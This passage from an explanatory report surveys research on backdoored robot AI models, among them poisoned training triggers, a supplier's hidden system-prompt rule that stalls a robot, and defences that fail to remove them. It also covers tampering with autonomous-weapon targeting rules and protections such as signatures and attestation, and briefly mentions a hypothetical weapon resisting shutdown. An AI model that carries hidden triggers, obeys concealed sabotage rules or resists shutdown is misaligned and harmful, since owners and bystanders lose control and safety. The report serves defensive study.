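Huang, Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who had full access to the model and ran its training, so their results don't show that a stranger could take over a robot by adding two bad recordings to a shared dataset. They tuned the trigger object's appearance and position to suit the model, then trained in a way that kept the many clean examples from outweighing the few poisoned ones. In simulation, with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, the full method completed the attacker's movement in 86.4% of trials on one set of tasks. The rate was 20.4% when they left the object untuned, and 68.8% when they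 tuned it but trained on clean and poisoned examples together in the usual way. Most of the attack's success therefore came from tuning the object, which requires access to the model, and that access is easy to get for models that anyone can download.

Two older methods, tested in simulation with the same share of poisoned data, were much weaker. Across four models and four sets of tasks, the better one made the robot complete the attacker's movement in 15.5% of trials, compared with 78.2% for the new method. The robot nearly always moved towards the trigger object, but often failed to lift it, carry it or set it down properly. On one set of tasks, an older method still made the robot fail the owner's task in 94.2% of trials, although the robot completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%. A partly successful substitution looks like a breakdown, as the altered code at the Saudi plant did.

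### Triggers outside the camera's view

*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot arm's starting posture as the trigger, instead of an extra object on the table that people could also see. The attacker poisons about a tenth of the training data and needs no access to the victim's model or its training process. Somebody then has to put the arm into the right posture. Guo and colleagues suggest that a maintenance technician could do this without attracting attention, because setting joint positions is a normal part of calibration.

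They tried the attack on a low-cost physical arm with five models and five tasks, running 100 trials for each task. The attack succeeded in 89.5% to 98.3% of triggered trials, but success meant only that the arm failed its task, such as by dropping the block. That is much easier to achieve than making the arm complete a movement the attacker chose. The results table gives no failure rate for untampered models that start from the same posture, so it is unclear how many failures the posture alone would have caused.

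Some of the simulation results seem inconsistent. On a set of long tasks, one poisoned model completed 48.3% of trials without the trigger, so it failed 51.7%. The attack's reported success rate on that model was 45.7%, which would mean that the arm failed less often with the trigger than without it. The results for a second model have the same problem. Either the attack did nothing in these cases, or the simulated tests counted attack success more narrowly than the definition suggests.

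The study also compared random and consistent wrong movements in the poisoned demonstrations for one of the models. With random movements, the attack worked in about 71% of triggered trials on average over the five tasks, and the arm succeeded only about 75% of the time without the trigger. When the wrong movements followed a consistent pattern, the attack worked in about 90% of triggered trials, and the arm still succeeded about 91% of the time without the trigger, much like a clean model. Guo and colleagues think the model treats scattered examples as noise and struggles to connect them with the trigger. An owner would notice the random version more easily, because it makes the robot worse at its everyday work.

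In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) use a particular, rare sequence of the robot's own recent actions as the trigger, so nothing unusual has to appear in front of the camera or in the user's instructions. They imagine a company that sells access to a ready-made robot controller, a language model that reads a summary of the laser scanner's data and outputs the next command. The supplier has hidden an extra rule in the system prompt, which the customer cannot see. Under this rule, the controller must stop the robot when the chosen sequence appears in the robot's record of its actions.

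The researchers tested three language models on three simulated four-legged robots, in rooms with one, two or four doors. Each robot had four minutes to get out. With the trigger present, the robots failed in 269 of 270 trials. In the other trial, the robot started so close to the door that it left before the attack began. Without the trigger, the robots got out in 240 of 270 trials.

The hidden rule was ordinary text that the models obeyed, so the experiment is as much an example of system-prompt replacement as of corrupted weights. It shows that the models reliably follow a conditional order. Because the researchers wrote the trigger sequence into the robot's record by hand, the experiment gives little evidence of how often the sequence would occur in normal work, or whether an attacker could cause it at a chosen moment. A supplier who didn't care about timing could wait for the sequence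 to occur.

### Training a backdoor away

Owners often train a purchased model further on their own recordings, and they may hope that this removes any backdoor. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this in simulation by training a poisoned model further on only clean demonstrations. They also degraded the camera images, in case the trigger depended on fine detail.

| Treatment | Instructed task completed, no trigger | Attacker's movement completed, trigger present |
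|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 steps of clean training | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| 5,000 steps of clean training | 90.2% | 73.4% |
| Image compression | 92.4% | 75.2% |
| Slight blur | 91.0% | 72.6% |

The backdoor survived every attempt to remove it. Some of the decline in its success rate probably reflects a general loss of skill, since the robot also got worse at its proper task. Five times as much training lowered the rate by only four more percentage points, so if that trend held, further training would remove the backdoor slowly. But 5,000 steps is short compared with the 150,000 steps of clean training that the model, judging by its label, had been through before the attack. Much longer training might work better, or it might do little except reduce the robot's ability.

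A buyer can't remove the backdoor either. Engineers often adapt large models by training a small add-on and leaving the main weights unchanged, and a suspicious add-on would be simple to remove. But the attackers in this study merged theirs into the main weights before delivery, so the buyer has no separate part to remove.

Guo and colleagues tried three other defences against the posture trigger. One was pruning, which deletes parts of the network to try to remove the backdoor. They deleted up to 10%, but the attack still worked more than 90% of the time and the robot's normal performance declined. With heavy image compression, the attack still worked 86% of the time, and the robot's normal performance suffered more. Semantic Shield, which steers a model's attention towards the meaningful parts of a picture during training, lowered the attack's average success rate only from 90.0% to 89.7%.

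Other researchers had designed the three failed defences for conventional image or image-and-text models, and two of them work on the model's visual input. A trigger that consists of joint angles isn't in the image, so cleaning the image was unlikely to help. The results show that defences have to cover every input the model uses, including the robot's own sensors and memory, but a defence designed for joint positions might still work.

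### Searching for hidden behaviour

An inspector who knows roughly what to look for has a good chance of finding a backdoor. Guo and colleagues showed this with a legitimate use of their method, in which a dataset's owner plants a harmless trigger to detect models trained on the data without permission. The owner tests a list of candidate trigger postures on a suspect model and ranks them by how strongly each produces the planted behaviour. The correct posture ranked first in 97.3% of tests and in the top ten in 99.7%.

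Unlike that owner, a buyer who suspects a hidden posture has no list that includes the right answer. The arm has six joints, and if each had only ten distinguishable settings, there would be a million postures. Testing them all on a physical arm, at half a minute per trial, would take almost a year. The attackers chose postures close to the normal one, so a buyer who knew that could search fewer of them, but the buyer would first have to suspect this kind of trigger.

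Obidov and colleagues proposed several ways to detect their hidden rule but tested none of them. A company that hosts such controllers could scan system prompts for odd conditions, such as an order that depends on the robot's past actions. This looks promising because the rule is written in plain words that a scanner or a person could read, but it depends on the host being honest. A customer could use software to watch for rare sequences of actions and put the robot into a safe mode when one occurred. Periodically clearing the robot's record of its actions would stop long sequences from forming, but the robot uses that record to avoid going round in circles.

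They also suggest using another language model to search for triggers. For this kind of controller, trying every possible sequence might be enough. The sample prompt in their paper allows six commands, which makes 7,776 possible sequences of five. If the customer can edit the robot's record, a tester could write each sequence into it, as the researchers did, and check the next command without moving a robot. A supplier could defeat this with a longer sequence, since there are about 60 million sequences of ten. But a longer sequence is also less likely to come up on its own, so the backdoor would be of little use to a supplier with no other way to trigger it.

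## Tampering with the targeting rules of weapons

The kind of hidden trigger that spoils a robot arm's task could make a weapon kill people its owner never meant to attack. Weapons that select their own targets follow rules, which may be settings in a file, a trained model or both. Intruders can reach these rules by the same routes as on other machines, but the public knows much less about such tampering because armed forces keep the details of their weapons secret.

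### What the rules control

The most basic targeting rule is the target profile, a description of what the weapon may attack. In an AI-guided drone, this may be a category of object, such as tanks, that a neural network has learned to recognise. Other rules limit where and when the weapon may attack, distinguish friends from enemies (often by a coded radio reply from friendly vehicles), and define when it must break off an attack. Some weapons also have rules for disabling themselves, for example after capture.

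| Rule | Result if an intruder loosens or replaces it | Result if an intruder makes it too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Attacks on the wrong kind of object, such as ambulances | Real targets go unrecognised |
| Permitted area and time | Attacks outside the battlefield or after a ceasefire | No attack anywhere |
| Friend-or-foe criteria | Attacks on the weapon's own side | Enemies count as friends |
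| Conditions for aborting | Attacks continue after a surrender | Every attack breaks off |
| Conditions for self-disablement | The enemy can reuse a captured weapon | The weapon disarms or destroys itself in normal use |

Suppose a weapon fires only if the first four rules agree:

fire = fits profile ∧ permitted place and time ∧ not a friend ∧ ¬abort

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", as before. To stop this weapon from firing, an intruder has to make only one of the four conditions fail. To make it attack a particular object, the intruder has to change every condition that protects the object. Sometimes there is only one. A hospital inside the permitted area may have no protection except the target profile, and an army's own tanks fit a profile for tanks, so they depend on the friend-or-foe criteria.

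Random rule injection would usually stop such a weapon from firing. If each condition came out true or false with equal probability, all four would permit an attack one time in 16. A weapon that drew new random values for each object would attack about six in every 100 it examined. If the values stayed fixed, it would probably never fire, but it would have a one-in-16 chance of firing at everything. Failure to fire can also kill people, especially if the weapon is meant to shoot down incoming missiles.

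Not every weapon has all these rules. In *Post-Westgate SWAT*, Nyagudi (2013) sorts autonomous weapons into three groups. Some are safe to use only if no friendly or neutral people are in the area, some rely on identification equipment that friendly forces carry, and some use software that is supposed to recognise and spare friends and neutrals. In the first group, the boundary of the permitted area provides nearly all the protection, so moving that boundary could be enough to cause a massacre.

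### Musandu's coded keys

The same researcher, an independent analyst in Nairobi who also writes as Nyagudi Musandu, published a more detailed design the following year. It uses a safety switch that keeps a weapon off until a description of the target turns it on (Musandu, 2014). Arkin's ethical governor instead blocks attacks that other software has already proposed.

The weapon's sensors first record features of a possible target, such as its location, movement, markings and sound. Software turns these into a "codified key", a record divided into segments. One segment classifies the target as hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined. Others indicate the time, whether the target is a combatant, and how much fuel and ammunition the weapon has left. The weapon generates a new key every time it senses a target, even one it has sensed before.

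Each key should then invoke one of 14 switching rules. Three of them start an attack without further human approval: one for pre-programmed attacks, one for retaliation against an aggressor, and one for targets the weapon has learned through observation are hostile. A fourth invites a human operator to attack. Four others make the weapon hold fire because the attack is forbidden, the target has surrendered, a ceasefire has begun or the key contains errors. Another aborts an attack under way. Musandu's example is a missile whose target appears to be a man planting a roadside bomb but turns out to be a toddler playing marbles. Three rules disarm or destroy the weapon after it is immobilised or captured, and the last two determine whether a new key overrides an earlier one.

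Musandu warns of "induced attacks", in which tampering, deception or interference with the switch makes the weapon fire when it should not. The term covers both sensor deception and rule tampering. Someone who shoots from beside a neutral building so that the weapon retaliates against the building has given it the wrong key but left its rules intact. Changing the ceasefire timetable makes the rule itself wrong, even if the key is right.

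Weapons can also exchange keys, so one can pass a target to another that has more suitable ammunition. A forged key could presumably bring in a weapon that nobody had tampered with.

### When two rules clash

If a key invokes more than one rule, the weapon's command module treats this as a "key clash", cancels any pending action, and waits for another key.

This can prevent some wrongful attacks. Suppose an intruder edits the pre-programmed attack rule so that it accepts ambulances. The key for an ambulance now invokes that rule, but it also invokes the rule against forbidden attacks, so the two rules conflict and the weapon holds fire. To cause the attack, the intruder would also have to disable the rule against forbidden attacks.

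An intruder can disable the weapon by changing only one rule, so that every key invokes it. Each legitimate attack would then conflict with that rule, and the weapon would never fire. An enemy without access to the software might similarly keep the weapon from firing by showing signs of surrender and hostility at once.

Cancelling everything isn't always safe either, because Musandu's design, read literally, cancels protective actions along with attacks. If the abort rule clashed with another rule while a missile was in flight, the weapon might drop the abort and let the missile continue. He also seems to make immobilisation trigger both disarmament and self-destruction, so a stranded weapon might do neither. Giving protective rules priority over the others would address this, but he does not discuss the problem.

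The effect of random rule injection would depend on how many rules each key invoked. As an illustration, suppose each of the 14 rules had a one-in-14 chance of responding to any key, independently of the others. The probability that one of the three attack rules responded alone would be

3 × (1/14) × (13/14)¹³ ≈ 0.08

and the probability for the three disarmament and self-destruct rules would be the same. The weapon would attack something or disable itself within about six keys on average, with equal odds of either coming first. If each rule responded half the time instead, clashes would cancel almost everything, and an attack rule would act alone for only about one key in 5,500.

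Musandu recommends fitting the switch to both a drone and the missiles it carries. An induced attack would then have to get past two sets of rules, though tampering with either set could still stop the missile.

All of this is an untested proposal by one independent researcher, who wrote no code and did not specify how to protect the rules themselves. The proposal is useful mainly because it makes a trade-off easy to see. The more readily a weapon cancels an attack when its rules conflict, the easier it is to disable.

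### What test teams found in American weapons

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published the best public evidence of how easily intruders could reach a weapon's software. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests in which military teams tried to break into weapons under development. Nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational tests between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that an adversary could use to compromise their missions.

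The methods were often simple. A two-person team got into one weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams could copy, change or delete data in the systems they tested. One system kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people who could get physically close to it. In another case, the developers had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again.

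GAO lists missile targeting among the software-dependent functions that might be open to attack. But it withheld the names of the weapons and the details of their flaws, and it does not describe any team changing a targeting rule.

The operators' reactions are just as relevant, because someone has to notice a changed rule before anyone can correct it. One team worked for several weeks without being detected. Another rebooted a system while it was working, and the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. In a third test, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the team, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. The erratic behaviour that reveals random rule injection is a useful warning only if the weapon normally behaves well.

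Some programme officials called the tests unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real adversaries have more time and money. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had just 41 hours. However, the weapons were still in development, so their makers may have fixed some flaws before soldiers received them.

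Software flaws are slow to fix once a weapon is in use. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months. This caution is reasonable, since a faulty update to a missile could be as dangerous as an attack, but known flaws remain unfixed during testing. Some weapons can also receive fixes only when they return to particular locations.

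Eight years later, some programmes were still testing late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the project to replace the B-52 bomber's radar planned to run two key cybersecurity tests after production started. Defence Department guidance recommended running them during development, when flaws are easier to fix. The B-52 has a crew and its radar is not an autonomous weapon, but programme officials said the new radar was important for targeting as well as navigation.

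### Problems that autonomy adds

Autonomous weapons have these weaknesses and some of their own, according to Vignard's 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. The shared weaknesses include software flaws that may be present in every weapon of the same type, and civilian components that may lack military-grade security. Autonomy can make such a flaw harder to notice because the operators are further away and less involved with the weapon. Using different software in different weapons would limit the spread of a flaw but make the weapons harder to operate together.

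Other problems arise when a weapon works alone for a long time. If it is out of contact, its operators cannot tell whether it still works as they intended. The longer it stays out, the more time an adversary has to find and exploit a flaw. Even if the owner finds the flaw first, they may be unable to repair the weapon remotely, recall it or shut it down.

Cutting a weapon's communications on purpose has the same drawback. Nyagudi proposed an "isolation policy" under which public networks could not control or reset an autonomous weapon, and feedback would flow only from the weapon to its command centre. This would close off a common route for intruders. But a weapon that accepted no messages would also not receive legitimate changes to its rules. If the two sides agreed to an early ceasefire, it would keep fighting until the end date stored before launch.

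Vignard also points out that learning systems sometimes find good solutions that no person expected. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, made a move that experts described as non-human. Operators who get used to such surprises may stop treating odd behaviour as a warning. This weakens a defender's main advantage against random tampering and also makes rule substitution harder to detect.

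In the paper's hypothetical worst case, an adversary turns an autonomous weapon on civilians or on the forces that deployed it. The defence analyst Paul Scharre has argued that one such weapon might do a great deal of damage before anyone could intervene. The indirect effect could be larger. Vignard expects that the owner might ground every weapon of that type while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, a human mistake or an attack. Corrupting one weapon might therefore put hundreds out of action.

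Investigators would have to consider many explanations other than tampering. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes several ways such a weapon could go wrong without an intruder. In one example, a weapon ordered to reduce enemy activity, which it measures by the sound of gunfire, begins to attack any source of loud noise, including building sites and fireworks. In another, a drone that should track enemy movements follows aid convoys instead. To an outside observer, either failure could look as if someone had replaced the target profile.

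These scenarios are imagined, and the paper reports no experiments. Colijn and Podar warn that a weapon might resist its operators' attempts to shut it down, but they give no case of this happening. Outdated training data is a less speculative risk. They note that a change of military uniform can make a weapon worse at recognising combatants. Its owner would then have to update the target profile during the war, perhaps repeatedly, and each update would give an intruder another chance to insert a different profile.

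### Interference with military drones

There is no well-known case of an adversary rewriting a weapon's targeting rules. In 2009, The Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to intercept video from American Predator drones, but there was no sign that they could control the aircraft.

Two years later, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed its communications and used false GPS signals to make it land in the wrong place. American officials blamed a malfunction. Even if the engineer was right, this was sensor deception rather than rule tampering, because the drone would have followed its own landing rules from a false position.

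ITPro's *US military weapons systems found to have vulnerabilities* mentions a hacker who stole US Air Force files about a lethal drone, a theft that came to light in 2018. The files could help someone plan an attack on the drone's software, but stealing them did not alter the drone itself.

Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, but it does not change the drone's stored rules. The drone may then crash or turn back, or it may continue without supervision if its makers designed it to.

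The lack of a well-known case is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. A government that had found a way to rewrite an enemy's targeting rules would want to keep it secret so it could use it again, and the enemy might mistake the attack for a malfunction or prefer not to admit it had happened. Still, jamming and false signals need no access to the weapon's software and work on many drones at once, so attackers have had less reason to try the harder method of changing the targeting rules.

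### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Drones that choose targets without an operator have already killed people in the war in Ukraine. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion article published shortly before a UN meeting on a possible treaty, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) summarises press reports of two attacks.

In the first case, in 2024, ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said, referring to everything in a selected area. If that is accurate, the area was the most important targeting rule, and an intruder could have redirected the attack by changing a few coordinates.

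In the second attack, in July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a filling station in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks. According to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on New York Times reporting, people sent the drone towards the area, but its onboard AI reportedly chose the specific object to hit. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

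Neither article suggests that anyone had tampered with the drone, and the deaths show how much harm such a weapon can do with its rules intact. Tampering would also be hard to prove. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone flies without contact, nobody can verify afterwards what it saw or what it aimed at. Investigators who recovered the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia established that the drone had no link to an operator and carried a commercial Nvidia computer, but to detect a changed rule, they would also have needed to recover the software and compare it with what the Russian operators had intended to load.

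Because the drone has no radio receiver, an intruder cannot send it a new target profile in flight, and its owner cannot call it back. The intruder would have to act before launch, through the supplier, the training data or the computer that loads the mission. The size of the change needed would depend on the design. If the AI recognised many kinds of object and a setting picked out propane tanks, changing the setting would be enough. If it recognised only propane tanks, the intruder would have to replace the model.

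A captured drone could help an adversary prepare such a change. Musandu argues that the only way to find out whether an autonomous weapon obeys the laws of war is to capture it, take it apart, reconstruct its program code and run tests. If the software and model are readable, an adversary's engineers could use the same process to learn the target profile and the conditions for aborting, then write replacements. They might also reprogram an undamaged drone and use it against its former owners.

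Commercial parts make such tampering easier. The drone in Zaporizhzhia used an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for AI tasks that anyone can buy. An adversary could therefore develop replacement rules and test them on identical hardware before sending them to a real weapon. Testing might catch the kind of error that gave away the intruders at the Saudi petrochemical plant.

An adversary who has studied one captured drone would still need a way into the enemy's workshops or suppliers to change the rules of the others. It may be simpler to use the captured drone's AI model to design decoys, or camouflage that the AI does not recognise. This sensor deception would work against every drone with the same model, without altering any of them.

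Suppliers are better placed to alter many drones at once. Help Net Security notes that makers of commercial components may not anticipate their use in weapons, so they may have little reason to protect them against a hostile state. A state that knew which parts or free AI models its enemy was using could try to plant altered versions. Tests by Huang, Chen and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in such a model could remain after a drone builder adapted it. There is no public sign of such tampering in the two attacks. Russia and Ukraine both now use autonomous weapons, however, and if builders on both sides started from the same free model, a backdoor in it could end up in both armies' drones.

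## Protecting the rules from change

A machine can check its rules against an approved copy before it moves, instead of investigators checking them afterwards. Much of the engineering in this field goes into protecting the component that does the checking.

In the earlier example of the hospital delivery robot, a settings file limits the robot's speed in corridors to 1 metre per second. An intruder wants to change the 1 to a 4.

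### Logins and signatures

A well-designed update service requires anyone who connects to prove their identity, checks what that person may do, and records the request. A porter's account can send the robot to a ward, but only a safety engineer's account can replace the settings file. Some military drones divide authority similarly. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes a NATO protocol that requires different levels of authority for operating a drone's camera and for changing its route. These checks stop an intruder who has no account, but the service on the Reachy Mini has no login.

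If the intruder has stolen the engineer's password, the next obstacle is the digital signature. When the engineer finished the genuine file, her software computed its hash, a short number that changes unpredictably if even one character of the file changes. A signing device then combined the hash with a private key, which never leaves the device, to produce a signature s. The robot holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. Whenever it loads the file, it computes

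accept = Verify(public key, H(file), s)

where H is the hash function. Changing the 1 to a 4 changes H(file), so s no longer fits and the robot rejects the file. Recomputing a number, which would defeat the checksum on the Hypershell exoskeleton, doesn't help here, because a new signature requires the private key. The robot also needs no network connection for this check, unlike the one Vanderelst and Winfield proposed.

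The check is useful only if nobody can skip it. *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (2018) reports that Nao and Pepper robots accepted unsigned firmware from anyone who bypassed the signature check. The check must also cover the robot's settings, not only its program. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) warns that attackers can modify or delete flight parameters that a drone keeps in unprotected memory. If the drone accepts new settings by radio during a flight, it must authenticate those commands too, because the signature on the original file doesn't cover them.

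IETF's *RFC 9124* (2022), guidance from an internet standards body on updates for small connected devices, lists the threat of an attacker changing data after a device checks it but before the device uses it. For example, a robot that verifies its settings file, closes it and reopens it a second later may read a different file. To prevent this, the robot can load the file once into protected memory, then check and use that same copy.

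### Verifying each stage of start-up

The intruder could instead alter the program that checks signatures. Secure boot defends against this. When the robot powers up, its processor runs a small piece of code that nobody can rewrite. This code verifies the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, and hands over control only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then verifies the core of the operating system in the same way.

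*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, notes that the weights of a vision-language-action model usually load after this process and need a separate check. The same goes for the settings file. The builder therefore has to extend the chain: the operating system verifies the control program, which then verifies the settings and weights before using them.

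With the chain complete, the altered signature checker fails at the next restart. Until then it keeps running, so a robot that stays on for months could drive at 4 metres per second that whole time.

Suitable hardware is already common. *SoK* (2025), a review of security in humanoid robots, describes Nvidia's Jetson computers, which use a key stored in fuses inside the processor to check their start-up software. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia carried a Jetson Orin, but it is not publicly known whether its builders used this protection.

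### Proving the result to someone else

Secure boot stops unapproved software from starting, but the robot's owner doesn't see the result. Attestation gives the owner evidence. It relies on a related process called measured boot, in which each stage records the hash of the next component before running it. A security chip keeps the record in a register r, which software can update only by the formula

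new r = H(old r, H(next component))

The final value depends on all the components and the order in which they loaded. An altered program cannot set the register back to the approved value, because its hash is already part of the calculation.

IETF's *RFC 9334* (2023) divides the rest of the work among a device that supplies evidence, a verifier that checks it, and a third party that acts on the result. In the hospital, the verifier would send the robot a new random number, and the robot's chip would sign that number together with the register's value. The verifier would compare the value with the approved one and send the result to the server that assigns deliveries. If the register includes the settings file, the change from 1 to 4 produces an unapproved value, and the server gives the robot no parcels. The server can only withhold work, so something on the robot itself still has to stop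 it from moving.

The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an answer that the robot gave before the tampering. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists such replays among the attacks that attestation must withstand, along with attacks on the attestation system itself. An intruder who controlled the hospital's verifier could add the altered file to the approved list.

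In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026) fitted a security chip to a small wheeled robot running ROS 2. The robot had to pass attestation before joining the network, and the system was designed to shut out any robot whose chip the owner had not registered. This delayed start-up by 314 milliseconds, which is negligible for most robots. All four attack scenarios targeted the network, so the experiment did not test whether attestation would detect altered software.

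They ran this check only before a mission. To detect anyone altering commands on the wireless link after that, they added a random timing pattern to the commands and looked for disturbances in it. They report that this revealed every such attack. The detector checked 250 commands at a time, about five seconds' worth, so a robot might act on several altered commands before the alarm.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a protocol for drone swarms in which each drone compares its own software with a known good configuration, so that the swarm can confirm that every drone is up to date. The comparison has to run in protected hardware, because malware could otherwise fake the result, as Stuxnet did.

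### Old files with valid signatures

A signature remains valid after its file goes out of date. Suppose version 7 of the hospital's settings allowed 4 metres per second because the robot then worked only in an empty basement. When the hospital moved it to the wards, the engineer signed version 8, with the limit of 1 metre per second. The intruder can now carry out a rollback attack, reinstalling version 7 to get the higher speed without forging anything.

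*Downgrade Attack on TrustZone* (2017) describes such an attack on the protected area of Arm processors. An intruder who already controlled the rest of the device could replace a repaired component with an older, validly signed version and exploit the old flaw.

The usual defence is a version counter. The robot stores the lowest version it will accept, m, and applies the rule

accept = valid signature ∧ (version ≥ m)

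After installing version 8, the machine raises its counter m to 8, so it will no longer accept version 7. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) calls the counter a ratchet because it can never go down. The signature has to cover the version number too, or an intruder could relabel version 7 as version 9.

The counter must also be stored where an attacker cannot reset it. *Rollbaccine* (2025) explains that restoring an old copy of a disk also restores any counter on it, and that software restarting afterwards cannot distinguish this from an ordinary crash. The robot therefore has to keep m somewhere the attacker cannot restore, such as in a security chip or on a separate machine with its own protection.

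Counters work less well for machines that have been offline. If a robot has been in storage since version 5, its counter will accept version 7 even after version 8 has replaced it. *A Modular End-to-End Framework for Secure Firmware Updates on Embedded Systems* (2020) treats this as a separate attack. An expiry date in each file would help, but only if the machine has a reliable clock. A weapon that takes the time from satellite signals might accept an expired file if someone falsified the signals. Expiry dates also create a risk for a weapon that is out of contact for too long, since it might reject the only rules it has because they have expired.

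Counters also complicate honest repairs. If version 9 is faulty, an engineer who wants to go back to version 8 has to sign its contents again as version 10. A dishonest engineer could also block every later update by signing a file with the highest possible number.

### HACMS

Even if every file is genuine, a flaw in a robot's wireless or camera software might let an intruder change the rules in memory after all the checks. To prevent this, the builder can keep the rules and the code that enforces them where networked software cannot write to them. The design that Nagaraja and colleagues modelled does nearly the opposite, keeping the system prompt and safety policy on the networked server.

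The US military research agency DARPA ran the main historical test of separation, the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The researchers worked on a hobby quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter of about 2.1 tonnes that can fly with or without a pilot. Each aircraft had a flight computer that controlled its movement and a mission computer that handled the camera and communications.

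Before the researchers changed anything, DARPA's "Red Team" of professional attackers broke into both. According to Cofer and colleagues, breaking into the helicopter took less than an hour. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) adds that the team could have crashed it or diverted it anywhere.

The researchers then rebuilt the mission computers around seL4, a very small operating-system core of about 10,000 lines of code. It comes with a mathematical proof, which a computer has checked, that the code does what its specification requires. seL4 divides the other software into partitions and enforces a policy on what each partition may read, change or send. Its proofs include the property

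partition P changes data x → the policy lets P change x

where → again means "implies". A partition also can't gain authority beyond its policy later. The camera software kept its ordinary, unverified operating system, but in a partition of its own. Commands for the flight computer had to pass through a component that checked their authenticity.

The Red Team received far more help than most intruders get. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they had the source code and all relevant documents, and took part in design meetings. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) says they had six weeks to attack the modified helicopter. When they failed to break in from outside, they received full control of the camera partition, but they still could not get out of it or disrupt the rest of the aircraft.

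In February 2017, the helicopter faced two attacks in flight. One came from a compromised USB device of the kind a maintenance worker might plug in. In the other, malicious camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace, which was an attempted rule substitution through a supplier's component. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes an autonomous flight whose safety pilot never touched the controls, while DARPA says two test pilots were at the controls. According to both accounts, the attacks did not affect the flight.

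Outside hackers later tried to hack the quadcopter at DEF CON, a security conference. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they could break into the camera software but not command and control. The organisers had disabled the drone's ability to fly as a precaution.

DARPA describes the attackers as mathematically guaranteed to stay in their partition, but the engineers claimed less. They had no single proof that the whole aircraft was secure, and the helicopter's flight computer still ran a commercial operating system that had not been proven secure. A compromised camera could still send false data, which other software had to check. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that the command channel was protected only against malformed or unauthenticated messages. A harmful command from an authorised user would have got through.

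The method suits a small set of rules that seldom change, such as the hospital robot's speed limit. Boeing's engineers did most of the helicopter's conversion themselves, which suggests that other manufacturers could learn the method, although DARPA acknowledges that the tools require training and investment. For a robot that runs on a language model, separation could protect the stored policy and the rule checker, but no one can yet prove that a large model will write sound constraints.

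### What a machine should do after tampering

When a machine detects an altered rule, its response can itself become a target.

| Response | Main benefit | What an intruder gains by triggering it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the file and keep the last approved one | The machine keeps working safely | Very little |
| Stop and wait for a technician | No further movement under suspect rules | An idle machine, or a crash if it was flying |
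| Erase the cryptographic keys | A captured machine gives up fewer secrets | A machine that needs new keys before it can work |
| Destroy the software or the machine | The enemy cannot reuse it | Permanent loss, and possibly injuries |

*SoK* describes a defense against physical tampering that uses fine conductive meshes, which break when someone opens a device. The break leaves lasting evidence and can trigger a response, such as erasing keys. If a drone stores its rules and AI model encrypted, erasing a 32-byte key makes them unreadable almost at once. This would hinder an enemy trying to learn the target profile from a captured drone. But anyone who could trigger the erasure in a hangar could ground the drone just as quickly.

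*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports a more drastic idea from a NATO workshop on software that defends military networks. Participants discussed agents with rules to guide their own behaviour, and suggested that any change to those rules might cause the agent to destroy itself, perhaps along with the device it affects. The suggestion is a single sentence, with no design or test.

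Making a weapon destroy itself when its rules are changed could stop it from turning on its own side, but it also makes sabotage much easier. Unlike the intruders at the Saudi petrochemical plant, a saboteur needs no working replacement logic and only has to change one character. Random rule injection, usually the cruder attack, would then work every time.

Accidents would also trigger self-destruction. If a storage fault corrupted the rules of one machine in 1,000 each year, a fleet of 2,000 would lose two a year even if nobody tampered with them. The owner's updates also change the rules, so the machine would need a signature check to recognise them. If that check worked, the machine could reject a bad file and keep using the old one. Self-destruction therefore seems worth considering only when an enemy is about to capture the machine, or when the checking software itself has failed.

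The same NATO report also proposes a less drastic measure, which is to physically separate a system's lethal parts from the parts that a learning agent controls. A person or conventional software would control the lethal parts, so tampering with the agent's rules would neither fire the weapon nor blow it up.

### What a valid signature leaves open

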